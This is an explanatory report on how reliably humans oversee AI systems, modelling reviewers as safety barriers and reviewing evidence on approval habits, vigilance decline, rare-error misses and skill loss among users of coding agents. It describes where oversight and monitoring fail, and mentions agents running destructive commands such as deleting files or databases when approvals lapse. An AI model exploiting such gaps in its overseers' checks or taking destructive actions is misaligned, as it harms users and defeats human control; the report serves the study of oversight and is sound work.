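If two reviewers checked every case and otherwise failed independently, both would miss an error 0.7% of the time in normal conditions and 5.8% of the time under pressure, so one decision about money makes a joint miss about eight times as likely. The calculation can therefore represent a pressure that affects several barriers together, which is much of what the critics say is missing.

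Risk_OMT, the successor to BORA, adds management factors that influence the working conditions, so one weak management factor can lower several grades. Mohaghegh and Mosleh (2009) proposed the framework that comes closest to an equation for drift. It links event and fault trees to simulations of how an organization changes over time. In such a model, financial pressure can reduce training, errors can then increase, and managers can respond by investing in safety again.

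Davis-Besse exposes two weaknesses in these models. First, they depend on someone grading the organization correctly. The NRC gave the plant only green ratings, its best color, from 2000 until the discovery, so an analyst who had converted those ratings into As and Bs would have lowered their estimate of the plant's risk. Second, the models limit how much a bad organization can raise the risk. In the example above, no organization can be more than three times worse than average, and a wider range might allow a factor of ten. The estimated frequency of a large break at Davis-Besse rose 6,000-fold, because staff had stopped controlling a process that everyone assumed they controlled.

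There has also been little validation. The published applications, such as a BORA case study on an offshore platform, mainly show that analysts can carry out the method and get plausible results. Showing that organizations with bad grades go on to have the predicted number of accidents would be much stronger evidence, but it would take many years of data from many sites.

Such models did not become a standard part of nuclear PRA either. GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to detect early signs of declining safety at plants, but the NRC objected that this would draw it into managing the plants. It later changed how it reviews safety culture, the priority that an organization gives to safety, and says it did so to recognize sooner when safety was declining at a plant. But these reviews rely on inspectors' judgment and are separate from the failure probabilities in a PRA.

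### AI developers and deployers

The same disagreement is now appearing in work on AI. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, want to assess AI with the barrier methods that their employer, the Norwegian energy company Equinor, already uses offshore. An AI system might itself be a barrier, for example by shutting down equipment, or it might monitor other barriers or advise the people who operate them. Ringstad and colleagues complain that current approaches rely too heavily on human operators as the last barrier and assume that meaningful oversight is possible.

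Their list of hazards includes unclear responsibilities, deskilling and a lack of resources for maintaining the AI model. They also recognize that a barrier's condition depends on outside factors such as staffing, competence and what managers focus on. Yet their framework, proposed nearly twenty years after BORA and in the same industry, still leaves these organizational factors for a possible extension.

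Leveson's followers would put the organization first. Her method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), begins with the losses to avoid and a diagram of who controls what. The analyst then asks how each control action could become unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it when it does harm, takes it too early or too late, or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst looks for what could lead a controller to do any of these things. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that its developer does not fully trust. He found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and he recommends it as an addition to capability tests and emergency procedures.

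Applied to the approval of an AI system's actions, a much simplified analysis might look like this:

| Controller | Action | How it becomes unsafe | Information that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Approves an action | Approves without reading | Results on planted errors |
| Team manager | Sets the number of cases per day | Raises it after a quiet year | Miss rate at each workload |
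| Audit team | Plants errors and reports the results | Uses errors that are too easy, or stops during a busy period | A check of the audits by outsiders |
| Senior managers | Set the release date | Fix it before the audit results arrive | Audit results that reach them directly |

A fault tree for a missed error might include only the top row. The other rows show how one deadline could weaken the reviewer, the audit and the response to the audit together. But the table has no probabilities, so a company could not use it to decide whether to spend its next dollar on harder planted errors or on more reviewers. A full analysis could also produce hundreds of unranked rows.

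A developer could combine the two approaches by using STPA to find everything that a launch deadline would affect, then running its risk calculation twice, once with normal values and once with all the affected values degraded together. In the invented BORA example, the two runs give 0.7% and 5.8%. The second run doesn't require a forecast of when the pressure will come, but someone has to guess how far the values could degrade, and Davis-Besse suggests that people inside the organization will guess too low.

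Rasmussen expected people to adapt to a larger safety margin and use it up, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. A company that added a second reviewer, for example, might then raise the quota for both. Rather than add margin, he preferred to show people where the limit of safe work is and let them practice near it. For reviewers, that could mean regularly showing them which planted errors they had missed.

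Whoever does the measuring must also be able to resist the pressure. FirstEnergy had to ask the NRC before relaxing the rule on its leak monitors, but a company that audits its own reviewers can usually make the audit easier to pass without asking anyone.

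## View: human oversight deserves little credit from the start

On this view, people miss most of an AI system's errors from the first day, so an analyst should give a human reviewer little or no credit for reducing risk. Aging models, monitoring programs and studies of organizational drift are ways to protect oversight that works, and they matter much less if the reviewer had little reliability to begin with.

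### Tasks that people cannot do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic version of this argument, about factories and cockpits. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. One of these is watching the automation for faults. Laboratory studies had shown that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it effectively for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for rare faults was "humanly impossible" and needed an automatic alarm, but someone would then have to notice if the alarm failed. Making operators keep a log would not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

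Her second argument applies even when the operator is paying attention. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it. The computer also works too fast and weighs too many factors for anyone to check its decisions in real time. The operator can at most judge whether a result looks acceptable.

The first argument may be weaker for an AI system that makes errors every week, because its reviewers have more to find. The second argument gets stronger as AI improves. Bainbridge also expected unused skills to decay, so her paper supports the modelers too. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies persisted in three fields that depend heavily on technology, although the technology had become faster and more reliable.

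Researchers, AI developers and government institutes at an international safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 concluded that people cannot approve every action of an AI agent that works through long chains of steps. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checks take almost 17 hours. The group recommended that agents pause for approval only at certain points, chosen by how risky and how reversible an action is.

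This limits how much credit the reviewer can earn. Suppose that the chosen points include 70% of the agent's dangerous actions, and that the reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous actions at those points. The overall miss probability is

1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37

and even a perfect reviewer would miss 30%. If the reviewer's own miss probability doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall figure would rise only to 0.44. Better selection of the actions to review would therefore help more than keeping the reviewer fresh.

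The group also favored relaxing approvals for agents that prove reliable. But if reviewers miss most of an agent's errors, the agent will seem more reliable than it is, and the organization will relax approvals based on a misleading record.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight requirements can fail and also do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies also make flawed algorithms seem legitimate, because an agency can point to the person in the loop instead of fixing the algorithm or deciding not to use it. He would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

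Suppose an agency will tolerate 10 harmful errors a year, and an algorithm makes 100. The agency assumes its reviewers will catch 90% of them, so it goes ahead. If they catch only 20%, 80 harmful errors get through each year, 70 more than the agency expected. Even if the reviewers later stopped checking altogether, that would add only another 20, so in this example the mistaken initial estimate does more damage than aging could.

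Ringstad and colleagues offer no measurements to support their complaint about over-reliance on people, but they describe an alternative used offshore. At Equinor, an operator's safety-critical task normally helps activate a technical barrier, such as a shutdown system, so the company does not rely on the person alone.

### How engineers limit the credit for human action

Nuclear analysts estimate operators' error probabilities through human reliability analysis. They start with a base probability for the type of task and multiply it by factors for the conditions. In *SPAR-H*, a method that the NRC uses to assess events and degraded conditions at plants, the base probability is 0.01 for working out what is wrong and 0.001 for carrying out a known procedure. Its eight factors include the available time, stress, complexity, and experience and training.

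For example, suppose an operator has to diagnose a fault. If a shortage of time multiplies the error probability by 5, stress by 2 and weak training by 3 (invented values), it becomes

0.01 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 0.3

The method has no term for the passing of years. An analyst could enter a worse training factor for year ten, but only after learning that training had worsened. The NRC also describes the human error probabilities in its existing plant models as industry averages, so a slow decline at one plant would barely affect them.

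A newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, splits a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Analysts following the NRC guide identify how each could fail and what makes failure more likely. For AI oversight, this would usefully distinguish a reviewer who doesn't read the output from one who reads it but can't tell that it is wrong. But the method still gives an error probability for one set of conditions, so the analyst would have to supply any trend over time.

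The chemical industry often uses a simpler calculation, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates risk to the nearest factor of ten. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, estimate that an operator under ideal conditions would fail to respond correctly to about 1 alarm in 20. Analysts normally round this up to a failure probability of 0.1, and basic LOPA normally allows no lower value. Even claiming 0.1 usually requires that the operator have at least 20 minutes to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and act. If the operator has more than 40 minutes, a full human reliability analysis often supports 0.01.

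Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives similar values. It treats 0.1 as typical for an operator in a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the best that may be achievable when alarms, instructions and training are handled with exceptional care and continually reviewed. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires a company that claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm and its operator to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems.

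A plant also needs evidence to claim the 0.1 for its operators. Bridges and Clark say a written procedure and a training program are not enough. They prefer to test each operator on each response about once a year. In their example, a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarms would need 2,600 tests. At ten minutes each, the tests would take about 22 hours per operator, or 1% of the working year. Testing a sample would take less time.

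In LOPA, analysts assign a constant failure probability of 0.1 to an operator who practices a response as often as required. If the operator practices less often, they set the probability to 1 because they assume the operator will always get the response wrong. The calculation does not represent gradual decline, such as that of an operator who passes every year by a smaller margin.

A slide in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gave the average failure probability for equipment as λT/2, the same formula as for the standby pump. For the operator, it gave a single human error probability followed by a question mark, with no failure rate or time between tests. Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, also noted how difficult it was to establish whether operators maintained their "estimated initial integrity", a gap that an aging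 model would fill.

LOPA also has a strict rule about independence. If one member of a work group makes the mistake that starts an accident, analysts normally give no credit to the rest of the group or their supervisor for catching it, because colleagues quickly come to trust each other. By the same rule, neither the engineer who wrote an AI agent's instructions nor that engineer's manager would count as an independent check on a mistake in those instructions.

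These values come from people responding to alarms, but a person reviewing an AI's output often has no alarm. The reviewer has to find a wrong answer among many that look equally plausible, which is closer to the monitoring that Bainbridge thought impossible. When three chemical plants tried the tests that Bridges and Clark describe, the examiner handed each operator a card describing the alarm, so the tests measured how operators responded but not whether they would have noticed the alarm. A company that used the 0.1 for its AI reviewers could be far too optimistic.

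### The ceiling on aging

A miss probability cannot exceed 1, so if a reviewer starts with a miss probability of q, the number of errors that get through can grow by a factor of at most 1/q as the reviewer's performance declines.

| Initial miss probability | Errors missed per 1,000 at first | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 800 | 1.25 times |
| 0.55 | 550 | 1.8 times |
| 0.10 | 100 | 10 times |
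| 0.05 | 50 | 20 times |

The second row gives the value for human oversight in the bowtie model of losing control of AI. At that value, aging in this barrier alone could not double the risk on a path through it. With two independent reviewers, aging can multiply the risk by at most 1/q², which is 400 if each reviewer misses 5% of errors but only about 1.6 if each misses 80%.

Aging therefore matters most where oversight starts out good. An organization with poor oversight gains more by improving it or adding a different barrier than by preventing further decline. Cutting the miss probability from 0.80 to 0.10 reduces missed errors to an eighth, whereas keeping it from rising above 0.80 avoids an increase of at most a quarter.

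A cap on credit works similarly. If an analyst never assumes a miss probability below 0.1, a complete loss of oversight can raise the true risk on that path to at most ten times the estimate. With a minimum of 0.01, it could be a hundred times. The cap protects only crudely against aging, but it doesn't require the analyst to forecast it.

The ceiling can mislead if the analyst averages over different kinds of error. Suppose that an AI system makes 1,000 errors, of which 800 are subtle and 200 are blatant. The reviewer misses all the subtle ones and 5% of the blatant ones, or 810 in total. If the reviewer stops checking, the number of missed errors rises by only 23%. But if a blatant error, such as deleting a customer database, does 50 times as much harm as a subtle one, total harm rises from

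800 + 10 × 50 = 1,300

to 800 + 200 × 50 = 10,800, more than eight times as much. An analyst should calculate the ceiling separately for each kind of error, starting with the most harmful.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the worst reviewer is one who does nothing. Gaube and colleagues point out that people can introduce errors and biases of their own. A reviewer who overrides correct outputs could leave an organization worse off than having no reviewer.

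### Oversight that works at first

Critics of this view reply that some people catch most errors, at least when they start. Bridges and Clark describe American nuclear operators who were tested every year on their responses to critical alarms and responded correctly within ten minutes at least 90% of the time. This reliability took a lot of training. One plant gave each operator about 200 hours of refresher training a year, including 60 hours of demonstrating responses to alarms.

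Green himself cites a case in which human review of an algorithm helped. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect were more likely to override an algorithm's risk scores when the scores were wrong than when they were correct. Experienced people can therefore recognize some errors without an alarm, but the case doesn't show whether they would still do so after years of relying on the scores.

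The credit reviewers deserve also depends on their task. Gaube and colleagues rank three tasks from least to most demanding: taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. An operator's ability to take over from a failed system is therefore weak evidence that the same person would notice a subtle error.

Organizations will also rely on oversight whether or not analysts give it credit. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require it for high-risk systems, and *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds the same reliance in the White House's policy framework for AI and in American state legislation. Giving every reviewer zero credit would also give companies less reason to pay for a careful reviewer, who would count the same in the risk calculation as one who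 approves everything.

The chemical industry's compromise is to make people earn credit, and an AI developer could do the same by starting reviewers with none and testing them with planted errors. To show with 95% confidence that their miss probability is below 0.1, a reviewer would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row, since someone with a miss probability of exactly 0.1 would do this only 0.9²⁹ = 4.7% of the time. Showing that it is below 0.01 would take 299 in a row. A cap of about 0.1 is therefore also close to the lowest miss probability that most organizations would have the resources to demonstrate for each reviewer, and they would have to repeat the test whenever the credit expired.

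## Do people check AI less closely as use, volume and cost pressure grow?

An aging model of oversight is useful only if reviewers get worse over time. If a reviewer misses 80% of an AI system's errors in the first week and still misses 80% five years later, the aging factor is zero, and an ordinary PRA with a miss probability of 0.8 is enough. Evidence that people check AI poorly therefore supports giving oversight little credit, but it supports an aging model only if the checking used to be better.

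Most of the evidence below comes from software developers who use AI coding agents, which write code, run commands and ask for permission many times a day.

### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve nearly everything it asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and a later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put it at 97%.

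An approval rate gives very little information about the probability that a reviewer misses a dangerous command, so a rising rate doesn't establish that checking has declined. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. A more reliable agent would also raise the rate, even if reviewers checked just as carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, which is a better sign of waning attention.

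The users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its individual permission requests, so they disagree readily when they have something they can judge. A command is often harder to judge than a plan. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that human approval played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, with some reports involving both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

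Many users also remove permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, a pace that can't last more than about a year because by then every active user would have such a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

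### New and experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.)

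Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Newcomers approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, experienced users have moved from approval to monitoring, and their overall miss probability might be no higher.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns and pushed back on its work after about 46% of prompts. They did so even when they left all the code writing to the agent, so they were clearly paying some attention to what it did.

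Interruption rates mostly measure steering, and a person can steer an agent well and still let it delete a database. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 65% said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Most of the pushback in *SWE-chat* also came after the turn had finished, which is too late to stop an irreversible action.

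In the survey, Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy compensated with other precautions. These developers tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they did not use more safeguards. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the developers who were aware of at least one security incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

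These self-reports come from a single point in time, so they can't show that anyone's checking has declined. But they make the more reassuring interpretation of Anthropic's figures less plausible for dangerous actions, as opposed to ordinary coding mistakes.

The people in Anthropic's comparison who reached 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because staff checked less or because the agent made fewer mistakes.

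### The same reviewers over seven months

Following the same people over time is better. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed AI-written code on GitHub, a site where developers share software, between January and July 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents. The study put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

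| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rates are low because most of the reviews only left comments. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not simply getting more lenient. The agents' pull requests were not getting smaller either. When the researchers fitted experience and calendar date together, approval tracked experience rather than date.

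Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a justified increase in trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That argument is weak because better code would produce the same pattern. Reviewers who find fewer problems approve more changes and write less about them. The agents received updates during those months, and the study had no measure of code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Some reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions, which would justify higher approval rates as they gained experience. The median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is not much for separating the effect of experience from other changes over time.

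Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed up on the same data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. They analyzed 10,104 of the reviewers' comments and found no reliable fall in how varied, specific or constructive they were. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as detailed as before. That would fit people reading some changes properly and letting others through, rather than reading everything a little less carefully. It is closer to the lapses in the earlier worked example than to steady wear.

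About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. A single aging factor would therefore describe few of them.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Measuring a miss probability requires knowing where the errors are. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the study was an evaluation, but not what it was evaluating. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

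This is the most direct evidence on automation bias in this section. Most of it concerns how closely people check rather than how that changes over time, but it also shows a decline within sessions. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

How much that decline matters depends on whether one counts the commands caught or the commands missed. The share caught fell by about 70%, but the share missed rose only from 83% to 95%, so about 14% more dangerous commands got through. This is the ceiling described earlier, where the miss rate is already so high that it has little room to rise. Someone who favors giving reviewers no credit could therefore accept all the experiment's results, including the decline, without changing a risk estimate by much.

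Ordinary users may not perform this badly. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and if it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The company also published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts with auto mode, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

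Auto mode would have allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused 6 of those, or about 5%. So a person reviewing only the commands that passed the automated check would have caught a smaller share of them than the 13.6% suggests.

### Attention within a session

A psychologist would expect a fall within one session. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for brief, occasional signals and detected fewer as time went on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. In Mackworth's work, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention made no difference.

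*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that vigilance typically falls within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of the drop in the first 15.

The recovery matters most for an aging model. If a break restores attention, it works like maintenance with an effectiveness close to 1, and a reviewer starts each day as good as new. The miss probability then rises and falls in a sawtooth, like the unavailability of the standby pump between tests, without accumulating over the years, so the analyst can use its average. A vigilance experiment is therefore evidence for managing shifts and breaks, but not for a rising failure rate over a career.

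It is also unclear how closely the laboratory task resembles the job. Mackworth's signals disappeared if nobody noticed them, whereas a permission prompt stays until the developer answers it, so the developer will see it but may miss what it means. The decline among Anthropic's testers may come more from getting used to prompts than from tired attention. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) point out in *Advances in vigilance research* that the cause of the decline is unsettled even in the laboratory.

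### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave specialists the same breast images in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers when the images were mixed into normal clinical work and 12% when cancers were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study.

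*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that the rarity of targets changes people's threshold, which is how much evidence they want before they say a target is there. Rarity hardly affects how well they can tell a target from anything else. Expertise made no significant difference. Small studies tended to report the largest threshold shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average.

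An invented reviewer shows how a threshold can do this. Suppose the reviewer gives each action a score for how suspicious it looks. Dangerous actions score 3 points higher than safe ones on average, and both kinds vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects everything above some threshold:

| Threshold (points above the average safe action) | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions rejected | Mistakes in 10,000 actions if 1 in 100 is dangerous |
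|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% | about 670 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | about 90 |

So a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should use the higher threshold when danger is rare. This is a problem only because approving a dangerous action usually does far more harm than refusing a safe one. It also explains the meta-analysis's surprising finding that immediate feedback on every answer makes the effect stronger, since most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

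*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes misses of rare targets mainly to wandering attention rather than to the threshold. The study tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials. Researchers also disagree about why vigilance declines, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites some who attribute much of the decline to a change in threshold.

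Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce missed errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals in one condition missed more than half the targets when 10% of items contained one, and pooling their judgments raised the miss rate. For example, if three independent reviewers each miss 60% of errors and the majority decides, the group misses about 65%.

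scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* offers an informal comparison for coding agents. It reports on a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players missed about a third of the threats across 409,000 decisions. Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command in a whole session, missed it 86% of the time. The rarity of threats probably explains part of the difference, but the players also knew they were looking for threats.

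### What happens when the AI improves

The rarest targets are the most worrying because people miss them most often. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a phone game about airport luggage and found that each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

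Suppose, as an illustration, that reviewers of an AI system behaved like these players, and that 1 in 100 of its actions is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the reviewers would miss 80 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. The developer then releases a version that makes a tenth as many dangerous errors. The reviewers would now catch only 27% of the 100 dangerous actions, so 73 would get through, nearly as many as before.

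This effect has a limit, because once the AI system makes fewer than 80 dangerous errors in 100,000 actions, fewer get through than at the start even if the reviewers catch none. But a company that multiplied its new error rate by its reviewers' old miss probability would underestimate the harmful errors, expecting 8 instead of 73.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. A logarithmic curve through Wolfe's two figures gives a miss rate of about 44% for targets that appear 1 time in 1,000, but the phone players missed 73% of targets that appeared roughly that often.

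None of this is aging in the nuclear sense. The miss probability depends on how rare errors are now, and not on how long the reviewer has been in the job. It would jump with each new model and could fall again if errors became common. An analyst who plotted it against calendar time might still see a convincing aging curve, because AI systems tend to get more reliable, and would then forecast the wrong thing when the next model came out. (Loss of skill is a different matter, since it may build up over time.)

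### More work for the same people

The volume of work is growing. The share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and people who use Claude Code spend an average of about 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's usage data. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write, and only 20% said they logged or audited what the agents did. Most (83%) found that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

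Time per review is harder to measure. For the GitHub reviewers, the median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The increase suggests a backlog, but because the interval includes time in the queue, it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

People at AI companies read only a small part of what the agents do. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI, based on the companies' public statements. OpenAI uses an AI model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with results about half an hour later. At Anthropic, a layered system passes roughly thirty summaries a week to people. The researchers warn that review requirements tend to stay the same while the number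 of pull requests climbs, and that staff trim monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Rasmussen described this kind of drift, but the researchers explain how it could happen and do not measure it.

If the number of people stays fixed, volume alone can weaken oversight. Suppose that staff can read 30 summaries a week and catch 90% of the dangerous actions in the ones they read. If the agents' work produces 60 summaries and the staff pick at random, the miss probability is

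1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

If the volume doubles and the staff doesn't, the chance of missing a problem rises to 1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.78, even though every reader is as careful as before. (A good system for choosing which summaries people see would do better than this.) To forecast this decline in oversight, a company needs to know how fast its agents' output will grow, which is probably easier to estimate than an aging factor for people.

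The evidence on cost pressure is thinner and mostly self-reported. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. When short of time, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had done it. One feared falling behind others who used AI. Some checked less on purpose, and others did so without noticing at the time. Part of this is good allocation of effort, since it can be reasonable to check low-stakes work less. But a deadline could also change the miss probability suddenly, without any gradual wear.

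Companies can also deal with overloaded reviewers by removing human review steps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review of every command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. In August 2026 the company began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Teams and Enterprise customers who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. If the people who review those pull requests get no extra time, they have about 20% less for each one, so the load may partly move from command review to pull request review.

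### A straight line or a plateau

An organization scheduling tests of its reviewers needs to know the shape of the decline in checking as well as its size. Laboratory studies suggest that the decline within a session is quick at first and then slows. Over months, however, Yu, Liu and Zhang found that a straight line fitted the GitHub approval rates better than a series of sudden steps. They didn't test a curve that levels off, but their figures show no sign of one. Approval rose by 6 percentage points across the first half of people's reviews and by 7 across the second half.

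That straight line describes the group. If each reviewer stopped checking abruptly, but at a different time, the average would still rise smoothly.

The use of automatic approval in Claude Code seems to grow more slowly as users gain experience. Anthropic plots its share against the number of sessions on a logarithmic scale, and the rise from 20% to 40% took at least 700 sessions. If the rise is a straight line on that scale, the share grows by about 5 points each time experience doubles, so it grows as much between 50 and 100 sessions as between 375 and 750. Anthropic expects the interruption rate to level off, and thinks it may already be doing so among the most experienced users.

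All of these measure behavior, and miss probability could follow a different curve. The table compares two hypothetical reviewers whose miss probabilities both start at 0.10 and reach 0.20 after a year. One reviewer's miss probability rises at a constant rate. The other's rises quickly at first and then levels off, and after t months it is 0.20 − 0.10e^(−t/2).

| Months in the job | Straight line | Plateau |
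|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

An organization that tested both of them on their first day and again after a year would see no difference between them. It would need another test to tell them apart, either in the first three months or after the one-year test.

If the plateau is right, most of the testing should come in those first months. After that, an occasional check is enough, and the analyst can use 0.20 as a constant in an ordinary PRA. The main mistake would be to use the first day's result. If the straight line is right, testing has to continue at regular intervals for as long as the person does the job, and an aging model is worth the effort.

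A plateau wouldn't quite refute the aging model, though, because under the age setback rule effective age also levels off while maintenance continues. Breaks, feedback or the occasional real error might have the same effect on reviewers, and the plateau would then last only as long as those continued.

Because present evidence doesn't justify assuming either curve, a sensible schedule would test early, continue at longer intervals, and test again whenever the AI system or the workload changes. It would also spread the tests through the working day. Anthropic's paid testers caught 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session but 5% after fifty prompts, so a company that tested them only at the start would have overestimated how many they caught later.

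## Does relying on AI erode the skill needed to oversee it?

A break can restore a reviewer's attention but not a lost ability to recognize errors, so loss of skill is the most likely form of gradual deterioration in human oversight. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes how people could lose this skill because AI has taken over the work they need to practice to stay competent overseers. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. The article doesn't estimate how fast the lawyer's judgment would decline, and an aging model would need that rate.

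### Experts, newcomers and institutions

An organization can lose a skill in three ways. Its experts can get out of practice, its newcomers can rely on AI from the start and never learn the skill, or it can stop employing people who have it.

Only the experts' decline resembles wear in a pump, because experts start out reliable and then get worse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, considers this the easiest kind of skill failure to notice and, in principle, to correct. Experts have earlier test results for comparison, and resuming the lost practice should restore the skill. Newcomers who never learned the skill have no earlier results to compare and nothing for retraining to restore, so on the bathtub curve they never finish the burn-in period.

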